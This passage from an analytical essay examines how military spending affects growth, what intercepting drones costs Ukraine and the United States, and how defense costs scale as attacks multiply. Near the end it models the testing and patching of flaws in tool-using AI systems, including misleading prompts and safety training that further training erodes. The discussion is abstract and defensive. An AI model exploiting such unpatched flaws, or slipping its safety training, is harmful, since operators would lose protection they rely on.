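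Chakraborty calibrated the model rather than estimating it from data, and chose the two innovation numbers, 5 and 60, to produce a plausible hump-shaped curve. The peak at 3.2% is therefore not evidence that any real country should spend that much. The formula also fails at military burdens above about 18%, where it implies that capital has negative productivity. Ukraine's economy still functions with a burden of 40%.

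A second example is a hypothetical war between the United States and Iran. The American burden doubles from 3.5% to 7%, and growth falls from 3.5% to 2.4%. Almost all of that drop comes from an assumption that the war destroys an extra 1% of American capital each year; the doubled burden by itself lowers growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. Iran's burden rises from 3% to 10%, which lowers its growth by 1.8 points, and destruction lowers it by another three. Iran's growth falls further partly because, in the model, its military research is less useful and its capital is more exposed.

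### What the cross-country studies have found

An effect large enough to matter over centuries could be very hard to detect in the data. In the AK example, each percentage point of military burden lowers growth by only 0.08 percentage points, while countries' growth rates differ by several points for reasons unrelated to military spending.

On average, studies find that military spending slightly harms economic growth. *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth* (Simpartl, 2024) combined 405 estimates from 67 studies. The average partial correlation, which measures how closely two things move together after allowing for other influences, was between −0.05 and −0.11, depending on the method. Squared, these correlations mean that military spending accounted for only about 0.3% to 1.1% of the differences in growth that the other influences left unexplained.

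Earlier reviews disagreed about whether military spending helps or hurts growth. Alptekin and Levine (2012) found a very small positive effect in 169 estimates from 32 studies, while Awaworyi Churchill and Yew (2014) found a negative effect in 243 estimates from 42 studies. Selective publication doesn't seem to explain much of the average effect, although Simpartl found that both positive and negative results bunched just past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

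Studies that covered longer periods tended to find less harm to growth. Simpartl suggests that long periods include times of both high and low spending, whose effects cancel out. The pattern would also fit the Solow model, in which growth recovers after the initial loss, but the statistical evidence for it is weak.

The main difficulty is telling cause from effect. A growing economy brings in more taxes, which can pay for more weapons, so military spending may look good for growth when it is a result of growth. A war makes military spending look bad for growth, because it raises that spending while wrecking the economy.

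Saeed (2025), in *The Impact of Military Expenditures on Economic Growth*, tried to isolate the effect of military spending on growth by using two events that should affect growth only by changing military spending. These were peacetime deliveries of imported arms, which often come years after the order, and fighting between states in neighboring countries. In data on 133 countries from 1960 to 2012, an extra percentage point of GDP spent on the military lowered growth by 1.10 percentage points, about four times the estimate without this method.

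Saeed's estimate is too large for lost investment to explain. Even if every dollar of military spending came out of investment, and each dollar of capital produced 30 cents of output a year, as in Chakraborty's main example, growth would fall by only 0.3 points. Military spending might do a lot of other damage, but a war next door might also hurt growth directly. The IMF finds that the neighbors and main trading partners of countries at war often lose some output too, so Saeed's estimate is probably too high.

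Other recent studies also disagree with each other. *Military Spending and Growth* (2025) uses data on 150 countries from 1960 to 2019 and finds that military spending lowers growth both directly and by increasing income inequality. *Defense Spending, Conflict and Economic Growth in Europe* (2025) covers 40 European countries from 1999 to 2023 and finds no direct link between military spending and growth per person, but finds that conflict itself strongly reduces growth. If the spending prevented even a few wars, it may have been good for growth on balance.

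In a policy brief on European defense, Fiott (2025) concludes that defense economists tend to think military spending doesn't contribute to growth. *Guns and Growth*, Ilzetzki's (2025) survey for the Kiel Institute, describes the evidence as mixed and cites a 2020 study by Dunne and Smith that found no relationship between military spending and investment. If military spending comes mostly at the expense of consumption, it may hardly slow growth in either model.

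Most of this evidence is hard to reconcile with a large growth loss from ordinary peacetime military spending, but it can't rule out a small one. If each percentage point of GDP spent on the military lowered annual growth by 0.08 percentage points, the world's current spending of 2.5% of GDP would leave its economy about 18% smaller after a century than it would otherwise have been.

### Rearmament and military research

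Large military buildups offer a clearer test than small yearly changes in spending. In the IMF study *Defense Spending*, Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) identified 215 large buildups in 164 countries between 1946 and 2024. To separate cause from effect, they excluded wartime buildups, fragile states and developing countries that export commodities from their main estimates of output. As a further check, they had the language model GPT-5 classify the motives for each peacetime buildup, reviewed its answers by hand, and kept 59 that foreign threats or alliances had caused.

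GDP was about 3% higher five years after a peacetime buildup began. The whole gain came from buildups that raised the military burden permanently, after which GDP rose by more than 6%. After temporary buildups, GDP peaked in the third year and then fell back.

There are reasons to doubt that this is good news for anyone who expects to pay for defense forever. Balima and colleagues called a buildup permanent if the burden stayed high over the next ten years. Countries whose economies do well can more easily keep paying, so they may be overrepresented in the permanent group. GDP also counts the weapons, so if military spending and GDP both rise by $30 billion, civilian output hasn't changed and there is no more to invest than before. Governments also borrow much of the money. According to the IMF, public debt rises by about 7% of GDP within three years of the start of a buildup, and higher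 debt can reduce private investment later.

The evidence on productivity is more encouraging. After allowing for how intensively the economy was using its workers and equipment, Balima and colleagues found little gain in productivity at first but a significant one ten years after a buildup began. Ilzetzki found a much faster effect in American aircraft plants during the Second World War, where a 1% rise in demand increased productivity by 0.4% within a year. The effect was larger on production lines already near capacity. Plants that could no longer meet demand by working harder adopted production-line methods from the car industry and outsourced more work.

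Military research has also produced or advanced technologies with civilian uses, including the internet and GPS. Ilzetzki estimates that a temporary increase in military spending of 1% of GDP could raise long-run productivity by a quarter of a percent. If that gain lasted, it would repay the original cost in about four years.

Not all military spending would raise productivity. The United States puts 16% of its military budget into research and development, but the European Union puts in only 4.5%. The EU also imports nearly 80% of its military equipment, so much of the learning happens in foreign factories. *Security at what cost*, by the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, finds that defense investment makes civilian suppliers more productive, particularly those that were already highly productive. But civilian public research seems to bring higher returns than military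 research. A group that cared only about growth would therefore fund civilian research instead of weapons, though Ilzetzki points out that voters may be more willing to fund research with a clear mission. Armies now also often adopt technology from private companies, such as drones and computer security methods.

Even a large productivity gain may not protect a group's share of resources. Ilzetzki's survey cites a study of microchip makers, which found that firms learned as much from foreign competitors' experience as from domestic competitors'. If military research spreads as easily, it makes raiders richer too, while only the peaceful group pays for it.

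### States that grew under heavy burdens, and one that didn't

The Soviet Union is the usual example of a country ruined by military spending, but nobody is sure how much it spent. For years the CIA put Soviet military spending at 6–8% of output. In 1976 it raised the figure to 11–13%, mainly because it had learned that the weapons it had already counted cost far more to make than it had thought. Estimates for the 1980s ranged from about 15% to 25% or more. The government's published defense budget was unreliable. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure nearly four times the previous official one. Planners rather than markets set Soviet prices, which made both the cost of the military and the size of the economy hard to measure.

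In the Solow model, a military burden of 7% lowers long-run income by about 4%, and one of 25% lowers it by about 13%. Even the highest estimate of the Soviet burden therefore explains only part of the much larger gap between Soviet and American incomes. Soviet growth also slowed while investment remained high, which is consistent with diminishing returns, so moving money from tanks to factories might not have helped much. But the military took many of the best engineers and materials, and a burden measured in rubles may understate that loss.

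Taiwan spent roughly a tenth of its output on its military for much of the 1950s and 1960s, while its economy grew by about 8% a year. The political scientist Steve Chan called this "the Taiwanese enigma". South Korea spent about 4–6% of its output in the 1970s, when its economy was growing just as fast. According to Ilzetzki, the South Korean government responded to President Nixon's threat to withdraw American troops by steering credit to heavy and chemical industries that could supply its own army. These industries nearly doubled in size between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. The danger helped to motivate this investment, but the credit paid for more of it than the military budget did.

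Israel's economy grew quickly for the country's first 25 years despite several wars. Its military spending reached about 28% of GDP in 1973, according to Saeed, and growth was much slower for the next decade. Oil prices and inflation also rose sharply in those years, so military spending can't explain all of the slowdown.

These countries show that fast growth is possible with a heavy military burden, but nobody knows whether they would have grown faster with smaller armies. If the AK model is right and capital wears out at 5% a year, an economy that grew by 8% with a burden of 10% would have grown by over 9% without it. Growth of 8% is still exceptionally fast, so the slowdown would be easy to miss. Countries in danger may also work harder at growth because their survival depends on it, and countries that are growing fast can afford larger armies.

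Foreign aid makes the comparison harder still. The United States gave Taiwan, South Korea and Israel weapons and money. If a country's armed forces cost 10% of its output and an ally pays for four of those points, the country's own burden is 6%, but published figures may show anything from 6% to 10%, depending on how gifts are counted. Even aid for roads or food can free a government's own money for its army. A group of peaceful allies still bears the cost of defense, but such aid moves it to the richest member, whose burden rises only slightly because its economy is so much larger.

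## What cheap drones have cost those who defend against them

The Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes, has made long-range attacks much cheaper. Russia builds its own versions, called Gerans, and has launched them at Ukraine since 2022. Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles at American bases and neighboring countries in the war that began on February 28, 2026.

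### The price of stopping one drone

Outside estimates of the price of a propeller-driven Shahed commonly run from $20,000 to $50,000. Interceptor prices vary far more. In *Iran war's new defence lesson*, Stephen N R lists prices from $5,000 for simple drones that crash into other drones to about $4 million for a PAC-3, a missile that the American Patriot system fires. The table assumes that a Shahed costs $35,000 and that one shot stops it.

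| Interceptor | Price | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian or Bandit interceptor drone | $5,000 | 0.14 |
| Coyote | $126,500 | 3.6 |
| Lockheed Martin's planned cheaper missile | $2 million | 57 |
| PAC-3 | $4 million | 114 |

The defender's choice of weapon matters much more than the exact price of the drone. This is also true of Russia's newer jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to catch. Stopping one costs between $2,000 and $4 million, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026).

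A few expensive shots can account for most of the cost of a defense. If a defender stops 99 drones with $5,000 interceptors and one with a PAC-3, it spends about $4.5 million, or $45,000 per drone. The PAC-3 raises the average cost ratio from 0.14 to 1.3. The ratio of 114 for a PAC-3 alone is therefore a poor guide to what a defender usually pays, but 0.14 is too low if the defender sometimes has to fire one.

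### A night's attack and a year's output

In October 2026 Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine, about 209 a night. Ukraine destroyed 4,859 (75%) of them, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*.

Suppose Russia sends 200 propeller-driven drones in one night, at $35,000 each, and Ukraine launches two $5,000 interceptors at each drone. The attack costs $7 million and the defense costs $2 million, so Ukraine spends about 29 cents for every dollar Russia spends.

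But SIPRI's figures for 2025 imply that Ukraine's yearly output is only about $210 billion, while Russia's is about $2.5 trillion. If the attack came every night for a year, Russia would spend 0.10% of its output on it and Ukraine would spend 0.35%, even though Ukraine would spend less than a third as much money.

Russia's economy is twelve times as large as Ukraine's, so Ukraine would have to stop each $35,000 drone for less than about $2,900 to spend a smaller share of its economy than Russia does. A majority with 99 times the raider's resources can afford to spend many times what the raider spends on each attack, but a small country next to a large raider has to spend only a small fraction of it.

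The choice of interceptor could still decide whether Ukraine can afford to defend itself. If it fired one PAC-3 at every drone, the night would cost $800 million, and less than nine months of such nights would cost as much as Ukraine's economy produces in a year. With the cheap interceptors, a full year of such nights would cost about $730 million, less than 1% of Ukraine's military spending in 2025. That figure excludes radars and crews, but even a total several times larger would explain little of Ukraine's 40% defense burden.

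A defender also has to consider what each drone would hit. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimates that Iranian attacks did $4.0–9.4 billion of damage to American bases. The Washington Post had identified 228 damaged structures, so the average loss was roughly $18–41 million per structure, including some of the contents. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it has even a one-in-four chance of saving such a building, but a drone heading for an empty field may not be worth a $5,000 interceptor.

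A low cost-exchange ratio can even be a sign of too little defense. Suppose 22 of the 200 drones get through and each does $1 million of damage. Ukraine loses $22 million that night, eleven times the $2 million it spent on interceptors. It would gain by tripling its spending if that stopped five more drones, although the ratio would look much worse.

### Running out of missiles before money

The United States could easily afford interceptors in the war with Iran but had trouble replacing them. It started the war with about 2,200 Patriot interceptors and 452 for THAAD, another system for stopping ballistic missiles, according to i24NEWS's *US has used "virtually all" long-range precision missiles in the Iran war* (2026). By late July it had 759 to 827 Patriot and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors left, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). In September, Oliverio's *Iran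 war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) reported the Congressional Budget Office's finding that the war had depleted two-thirds of American missile interceptors.

These figures imply that the Patriot stock fell by about 1,400 missiles, which would cost $5.6 billion to replace at $4 million each. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts a $1.07 trillion defense bill at 3.22% of GDP, which implies an American economy of about $33 trillion. So the United States used up almost two-thirds of its Patriots, and replacing them would cost less than 0.02% of a year's output.

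Money can't quickly replace advanced interceptors, because industrial limits keep manufacturers from speeding up production beyond a certain point, according to CSIS research summarized by POGO, a group that monitors the US government. Until the stocks recover, the United States has fewer missiles for a possible war in the western Pacific. The stocks were already under strain before the 2026 war. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* notes that American forces reportedly fired 150 THAAD interceptors in the Twelve Day War of June 2025, a third as many as they had when the 2026 war began.

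A shortage like this puts a country in more danger without showing up in its defense burden, because the country can't spend money on missiles that nobody has made yet. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the United States and its partners may have to take more risks in choosing which attacks to intercept. A group can therefore have a light burden and still lack adequate defense.

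Cheap drones caused only part of the shortage. Patriots and THAAD are the main defense against ballistic missiles, and Park sees no good alternative to them, so much of the demand for them would have remained even with a perfect $5,000 drone interceptor.

The Congressional Budget Office put the direct cost of the whole Iran war to the United States at about $38 billion by August 1, plus about $2 billion for each further month, according to CBS News' *Iran war could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates*. The $38 billion, which covers the first five months, is about 0.11% of a year's output. CSIS's estimate, made after the June ceasefire agreement, was $40 billion, including $26.1 billion for munitions. The munitions figure includes the bombs and missiles that American forces used to attack Iran, so it greatly overstates the cost of defense.

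The daily cost fell quickly. Officials reportedly told Congress that the first six days cost $11.3 billion, or $1.9 billion a day. The Pentagon later put the total at $29 billion, excluding damage to bases, which leaves at most about $540 million a day for the other 33 days of active combat. Iranian launches had dropped by 80–90% after the first days, so the coalition needed fewer interceptors. But American forces had also switched from mostly long-range weapons, such as the $2.6 million Tomahawk cruise missile, to mostly short-range ones, such as guided bombs that cost about $100,000. This made attacking cheaper, so the fall in daily cost is weak evidence that defense became cheaper.

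### What Washington plans to spend

The war has led to large funding requests. Park reports that the Trump administration asked for $95 billion for munitions in the 2027 defense budget and another $21 billion in a separate request for the war. The Army's part of the 2027 request includes more than $20 billion for THAAD and Patriot interceptors, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine. The Pentagon has also asked carmakers, including Ford and General Motors, to consider making weapons.

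According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the committee's 2027 bill would provide $35.6 billion for air and missile defense, including $32 billion for additional interceptors. It would also provide $47.2 billion for munitions, which appears to include many of the same missiles. The $32 billion would buy a lot of interceptors, but it is only about 0.1% of American output, compared with a total defense burden of about 3%. In *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, nevertheless judges the increase in the budget request necessary but insufficient.

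Senators seem to expect the higher spending to last. Their bill moves nearly $69 billion the administration requested as one-time money into regular annual funding, and the committee argues that one-time funding can't rebuild the stocks. Factories won't expand without several years of orders, so a shortage that arose in weeks can raise spending for much longer.

The most expensive project, a national missile defense system now called Golden Dome, has little to do with cheap drones. CBO estimates that a system like the one President Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, an average of $60 billion a year, or about 0.18% of current output. Space-based interceptors account for about 70% of the acquisition cost. The Senate bill would provide $9.4 billion for Golden Dome in 2027. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*, the White House was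 still asking Congress in November 2026 to allow $5 billion more for it under a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds the government until Congress passes a budget.

### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

Ukraine couldn't wait years for new missiles, so it turned to interceptor drones. It tried them in combat in 2025 and began using them on a large scale in 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March, and that by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, but its attacks declined noticeably in the following months.

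Each kill costs more than the price of one interceptor, because some miss. If one in three $5,000 interceptors hits, each kill costs $15,000. The defender spends no more per kill than the price of a $35,000 Shahed as long as at least one in seven hits. That is a wide margin, but drones that dodge or fly faster could eliminate it.

The Guardian's production is also easier to expand than that of advanced missiles because it uses commercial microchips and navigation parts. Stephen N R reports that factories linked to its developer, the Florida startup Powerus, make about 3,000 interceptors a month and aim for 15,000 by mid-2027. Against October's 6,473 Russian drones, the current output would provide fewer than one interceptor for every two drones, and the planned output more than two for each drone. By comparison, Lockheed Martin doesn't expect to test its $2 million missile until 2028.

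Guns and jamming can be even cheaper. Ukraine's mobile fire groups drive to a drone's expected path and shoot at it. The ammunition is cheap, but guns have a short range, so the country needs many crews and pays for them even on nights without attacks. A jammer can make a drone lose its way without using any ammunition, until the attacker fits a better navigation system. Lasers also cost very little per shot, though bad weather weakens the beam. The British defense ministry puts a shot from its DragonFire laser at about £10, excluding the cost of the laser itself.

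Ukraine's monthly totals can't be used to compare the cost per kill of different air defenses because they combine the results. The armed forces credit aircraft, missiles, fire groups, interceptor drones and electronic warfare together with stopping 89% of conventional Shaheds in October. *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) reports that fire groups and interceptor drones catch most of the slow drones, but that a gap remains in the defense against ballistic missiles. None of the cheap methods can stop those, so Ukraine must also keep buying expensive air-defense missiles.

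### Does the drone always get through?

*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) concludes that air defense copes with drones better than most observers assume. The title refers to the British politician Stanley Baldwin's 1932 warning that "the bomber will always get through."

Calcara and colleagues considered two ways in which a new aircraft could help attackers. It could avoid detection, or it could arrive in such numbers that the defenders run out of ammunition or can't shoot at every one. They used radar engineering to argue that being small, slow and low-flying hides drones less than many observers expected. How well radar detects an object depends more on its shape, its angle and the radar's frequency than on its size. Radars often filter out slow objects, but operators can change the filters. Radars on masts, hills or aircraft can also detect low-flying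 drones from farther away.

They also objected to comparing future drones with today's defenses, since better sensors and machine learning will improve defenses too. They made no firm prediction but warned against assuming that attackers will gain more than defenders.

The wars since then support much of this. Ukraine now stops about nine in ten conventional Shaheds, and the coalition intercepted up to 90% of the drones and missiles that Iran fired at American bases. These rates are high for weapons that many people expected to be very hard to stop.

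But the study covered only drones above 600 kilograms, such as the American Reaper, and excluded very small ones because they lack range and payload. A Shahed weighs around 200 kilograms and can fly more than a thousand kilometers, partly because it doesn't need to return. It is also cheap enough to launch by the thousands, which makes it better suited to overwhelming defenses than the aircraft in the study.

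Calcara and colleagues also measured how well drones penetrate defended airspace rather than how much it costs to stop them, because they considered relative cost too hard to measure. Their conclusion can therefore be right even when defense is very expensive. A country that stops 90% of drones with $4 million missiles has good air defense, but it also has a serious financial problem. CSIS points out that when thousands of drones attack, even 10% getting through does a lot of damage.

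### How quickly defenders caught up

Ukraine had to adapt quickly to Russia's jet-powered drones, which were faster than earlier targets. Russia launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues, who say Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate them. Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was shooting down only 55% of them by late September.

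*Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Armed Forces of Ukraine and Vivdych, 2026) reports that the rate then rose to 66% in October and 77% in the last full week of November. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief as saying it was 80% by early December. The share of drones that escaped had fallen by more than half in ten weeks.

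The share of jet drones that escaped fell by about a third between October and the last full week of November, but the number escaping each week fell by only about 15%, because Russia launched more of them. October's totals are consistent with about 3,900 jet drones, of which 1,300 escaped, or roughly 300 a week. In the November week, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 out of about 1,100. The commander-in-chief called the 20% that still escaped "a bloody awful situation" for the air defense forces.

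Ukraine adapted to jet drones much faster than to the original Shahed. It needed more than three years after the first Shahed attacks in 2022 to use cheap interceptors on a large scale, but about half a year after the first large wave of jet drones to stop four in five of them. By then it already had interceptor crews and factories, and it could also use aircraft and other air defenses.

Stopping a particular type of drone became cheaper as defenders adapted, but they still had to pay for new defenses. Ukraine must maintain its defenses against the slower drones, which Russia still launches, and now also make interceptors for the jet-powered ones. Repeated adaptation also has costs that the price of an interceptor doesn't include, such as research, new factories and equipment that soon becomes obsolete.

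Ukraine's President Zelenskyy, citing captured Russian documents, says Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle before they strike. That would be about 0.5% of Russia's output. If Ukraine had to spend a dollar for every Russian dollar, it would need nearly 6% of its own output. If it had to spend only 29 cents for every Russian dollar, the ratio from the single-night example, it would need 1.6%. Ukraine's continuing burden therefore depends heavily on whether it can make interceptors for jet drones almost as cheap as those for slower drones before Russia changes its drones again.

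## How the cost of defense grows with the number of attacks

Every drone that Russia adds to an attack takes at least one more interceptor to stop, so Ukraine's costs rise at least in proportion to the number of drones. Stopping 200 drones a night with cheap interceptors would cost about 0.35% of Ukraine's output, so stopping 200,000 a night the same way would cost about three and a half times its output.

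If AI made attacks a thousand times more common, few groups could afford to pay for a separate defense against each one. But some defenses, such as a wall or a software fix, are paid for once and stop many attacks.

### Filling the gaps

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and software flaws, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

In the invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border. The attacker masses its troops at a few points. Only a limited number can fight effectively at one point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and are an easy target for artillery. Defenders also fight from behind cover, so the attacker needs a larger force than the defender to break through.

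One of their examples has a border with ten points, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. If one unit is the largest force that fits at a point, the formula gives these results when both sides have equal forces:

| Each side's total force | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

If the defender spreads one unit evenly across ten points, each point gets a tenth of a unit, and an attacker who concentrates everything on one point gets most of the force through. If the defender has five units, each point gets half a unit, which is enough to stop even a full unit from breaking through.

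Those five units would also stop an attacker with fifty units, or five thousand, because no more than one attacking unit fits at any point on the border. The number of defending units needed therefore has an upper limit, which depends on the length of the border rather than the size of the enemy. But the model covers only a single battle, and the defenders might be worn down when later waves attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe guessed that adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the basic pattern, but they hadn't studied this in depth.

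Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies misled Germany about where they would land, which forced the Germans to spread their troops thinly. But the Allies were already running out of room on Sword Beach, so if both sides had had far more troops, the Germans could have defended every plausible beach more easily.

The software model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, each side finds some at random, and the defender fixes all those it finds. If each side finds one, the attacker almost certainly has a zero day. If each finds 500, the defender fixes about half of the attacker's flaws, so the attacker has about 250 zero days. If each finds 990, the attacker still has about ten, and one may be enough to break in. If each finds all 1,000, none are left. A thousandfold increase in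 effort on both sides therefore leaves the defender better off, but smaller increases can leave it much worse off.

This model assumes that no new flaws appear. In practice, developers add some with each update, so the defender reaches safety only if it finds flaws faster than developers add them. But if both sides search with similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

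Defenders win at high spending in both models because they can eventually cover every point, and attacks on a fully covered point fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that full coverage is possible in missile defense, because interceptors packed closely enough to block every path would get in each other's way. If a defender fires two interceptors at each of 100 missiles, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, about four missiles get through. With a thousand times as many missiles and interceptors, about 4,000 get through. To keep the number at four, the defender would need between six and seven interceptors for each missile, which is more than 3,000 times the original total. The cost of defense would therefore grow faster than the number of attacks.

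Swarms of defensive drones might scale better than missiles, since they can hover and coordinate, and each drone can fight several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this plausible but far from certain. Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones destroy themselves when they hit a target, so for now their cost grows with the number of attacks more like that of missiles.

### Adding layers

A thousand copies of the same computer worm are hardly more dangerous to a given target than one, because a defense that stops one copy will usually stop them all. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) examines what would change if AI made every attack different.

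In Lohn's model, an attack must get past n layers of defense, such as passwords, firewalls and monitoring software. Each layer fails with probability p, independently of the others, so one attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

When L and pⁿ are small, this means that the number of attempts needed for a breach chance of L is about

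N ≈ L/pⁿ.

Lohn's main example starts with five attacks against ten weak layers of defense, each of which fails 43% of the time, so the chance of a breach is about one in a thousand. If the number of attacks grows a thousandfold, adding about eight layers keeps the risk roughly the same. A millionfold increase requires adding about sixteen. If every layer costs the same, a thousandfold rise in attacks raises the cost of defense by only about 80%.

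The defender could instead keep ten layers and cut each layer's failure rate from 43% to about 22%, which would also offset a thousandfold increase in attacks. But if better attack methods raised each layer's failure rate from 43% to 60%, the effect would be the same as a 28-fold increase in attacks.

Layers can also help by slowing attackers down until someone notices them. If AI speeds up detection and attack equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before. Attackers can make more attempts, but a few more layers make up for that. If attackers get through each layer in half the time and detection is no quicker, the defender needs twice as many layers to keep each attack's chance of success the same. Defenders can respond by slowing everything down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. Many attackers already move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

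### Attackers who learn

So far, we have assumed that attackers learn nothing from earlier attempts. In the worst case that Lohn considers, an attacker learns exactly how to break a layer from one failed attempt, and the layer stays broken. The attacker then needs only two attempts per layer, or about 2n for n layers. If nobody noticed, eighteen layers that could withstand thousands of independent attempts would fall after about 36.

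Detecting the attacker changes this, because the defender can then remove the intruder, reset passwords and repair every broken layer. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes an average of 20 tries to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each try. By Lohn's formula, the chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%.

That formula uses the average number of tries for every attacker, but lucky attackers need fewer. If each try has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker has about an even chance of getting through each layer undetected. An attacker would get through all fifteen about once in 22,000 campaigns, so among 100,000 attackers, a few would almost certainly succeed. It would take 22 layers to bring the chance of any breach back below 5%. That is only seven more layers, and each further thousandfold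 rise in attackers would require about ten more, so Lohn's main conclusion still holds.

The model also leaves out cooperation on both sides. Attackers who shared what they learned would need fewer tries, and a repair made after catching one attacker might stop others using the same flaw.

### When layers fail together, and what they cost

Adding layers works so well in these formulas because they assume that layers fail independently. In practice, an attacker with a stolen administrator password might switch off ten layers at once. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds through a shortcut like that, 5,000 attempts have a 39% chance of causing a breach, even if the defender has a hundred layers. Without the shortcut, eighteen layers would keep that risk to about 0.13%. Once a defender has enough layers to make ordinary failures rare, it should spend its money on finding and removing shortcuts.

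Some systems can't have many layers of defense. Lohn notes that a public web service, for example, may have only a few between an attacker and the data.

Each layer may also get in the way of work by slowing computers or annoying the people who use them. If each layer reduced the remaining output by 1%, ten layers would reduce output by 9.6% and eighteen would reduce it by 16.5%. Going from ten layers to eighteen to handle a thousandfold rise in attacks would therefore add about seven percentage points to the group's defense burden. That is far less than the group would spend if it paid for each attack, but still a larger share of output than most countries spend on their armies.

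### Finding and fixing every flaw

Layered defenses leave the underlying flaws in place. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied whether a defender can remove every flaw by repeatedly testing a system and fixing what the tests find. They focused mainly on AI systems that read documents and use tools, where the attack surface includes every prompt, conversation or file that could mislead the system.

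They proved that the defender will eventually cover a finite attack surface with probability 1, under three conditions:

- Each unfixed attack has at least some fixed chance, ε, of being found in every round of testing.
- The defender fixes whatever the tests find before the next round.
- Later updates don't undo earlier fixes.

If there are N possible attacks and the defender has a chance ε of finding each one per round, the chance that any remain unfound after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. When ε is 1%, the defender needs about 1,840 rounds to be 99% sure of having found all of a million attacks, and about 2,530 rounds for a billion.

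If a defender has a 1% chance of finding each attack in each round, the time needed to find them all grows slowly with the number of attacks, but the cost may not. Keeping that 1% chance when there are a thousand times as many attacks may require a thousand times as many tests per round. If the defender instead tests one randomly chosen attack per round, it needs an average of about 7,500 rounds to cover 1,000 attacks and 14.4 million to cover a million, about 1,900 times as many.

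Broader fixes can avoid this problem. If the million attacks belong to 1,000 equally large families, and fixing one attack blocks its whole family, the defender again needs about 7,500 rounds. Blocking the exact wording of one malicious prompt therefore helps much less than removing the weakness it exploits.

Each condition can fail in practice. Further training can weaken an AI system's earlier safety training, so a fixed flaw may return. Testers may also lose interest in a hard-to-find flaw. If their chance of finding it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, they will still find it eventually, but if it falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that they never will. And if an organization learns of a flaw only because an attacker used it, the fix comes too late to prevent the first loss.

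The attack surface may also keep growing, because AI systems that accept longer conversations or use more tools give attackers new possibilities. Majumdar and Chavan showed that the defender can still eventually fix every flaw, even though some other flaw may be open at every moment. For example, if 100 new flaws appear each month and the defender then fixes half of all open flaws, the number left settles at about 100. No single flaw is likely to last long, but there are always about 100 for an attacker to find.

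### Making attacks unprofitable

A defender with open flaws may still be safe if nobody finds it worthwhile to look for them. Majumdar and Chavan modeled the search as a race between the defender and an attacker to find a flaw. The defender closes the flaw if it gets there first; otherwise the attacker profits from the flaw until the defender repairs the damage.

Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws and μ the rate at which it repairs a successful attack. The attacker gains v for each unit of time it stays inside the system, pays c for each unit of search effort, and finds flaws at a rate of r per unit of effort. A small amount of effort gives it a chance of winning of about r/m per unit, and a win is worth v/μ on average. It therefore won't search at all if

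mμ ≥ vr/c.

The effects of discovery and repair multiply, so doubling both does as much as quadrupling one. If the defender has to add to both, deterrence costs least when it ends up with equal amounts of each, including what it started with. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, deterring the attacker takes 2.58 units of extra spending if the defender improves both, but 3.40 if it improves only discovery.

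The cost of deterrence then grows with the square root of the threat. If attacks become a thousand times cheaper, c falls by a factor of a thousand, and the cheapest deterrent costs about 32 times as much. That is much less than a thousandfold increase, but much more than the 80% increase in Lohn's model.

Deterrence may not be worth that price. As attacks get cheaper in the example, the defender does better to accept some break-ins and end them quickly. When the attacker's costs are about a fifth of those at which deterrence becomes worthwhile, it is best to spend all the extra money on repair. Compared with a defender who can improve only discovery, this cuts the attacker's expected time inside the system by more than 60% and reduces total spending and losses from 6.57 to 4.10.

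Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to attack data. They also assume that an attacker's gains build up over time. Quick repair does little to discourage someone who can copy all the files or wreck a power station within a minute of getting in.

### How much protection is worth buying

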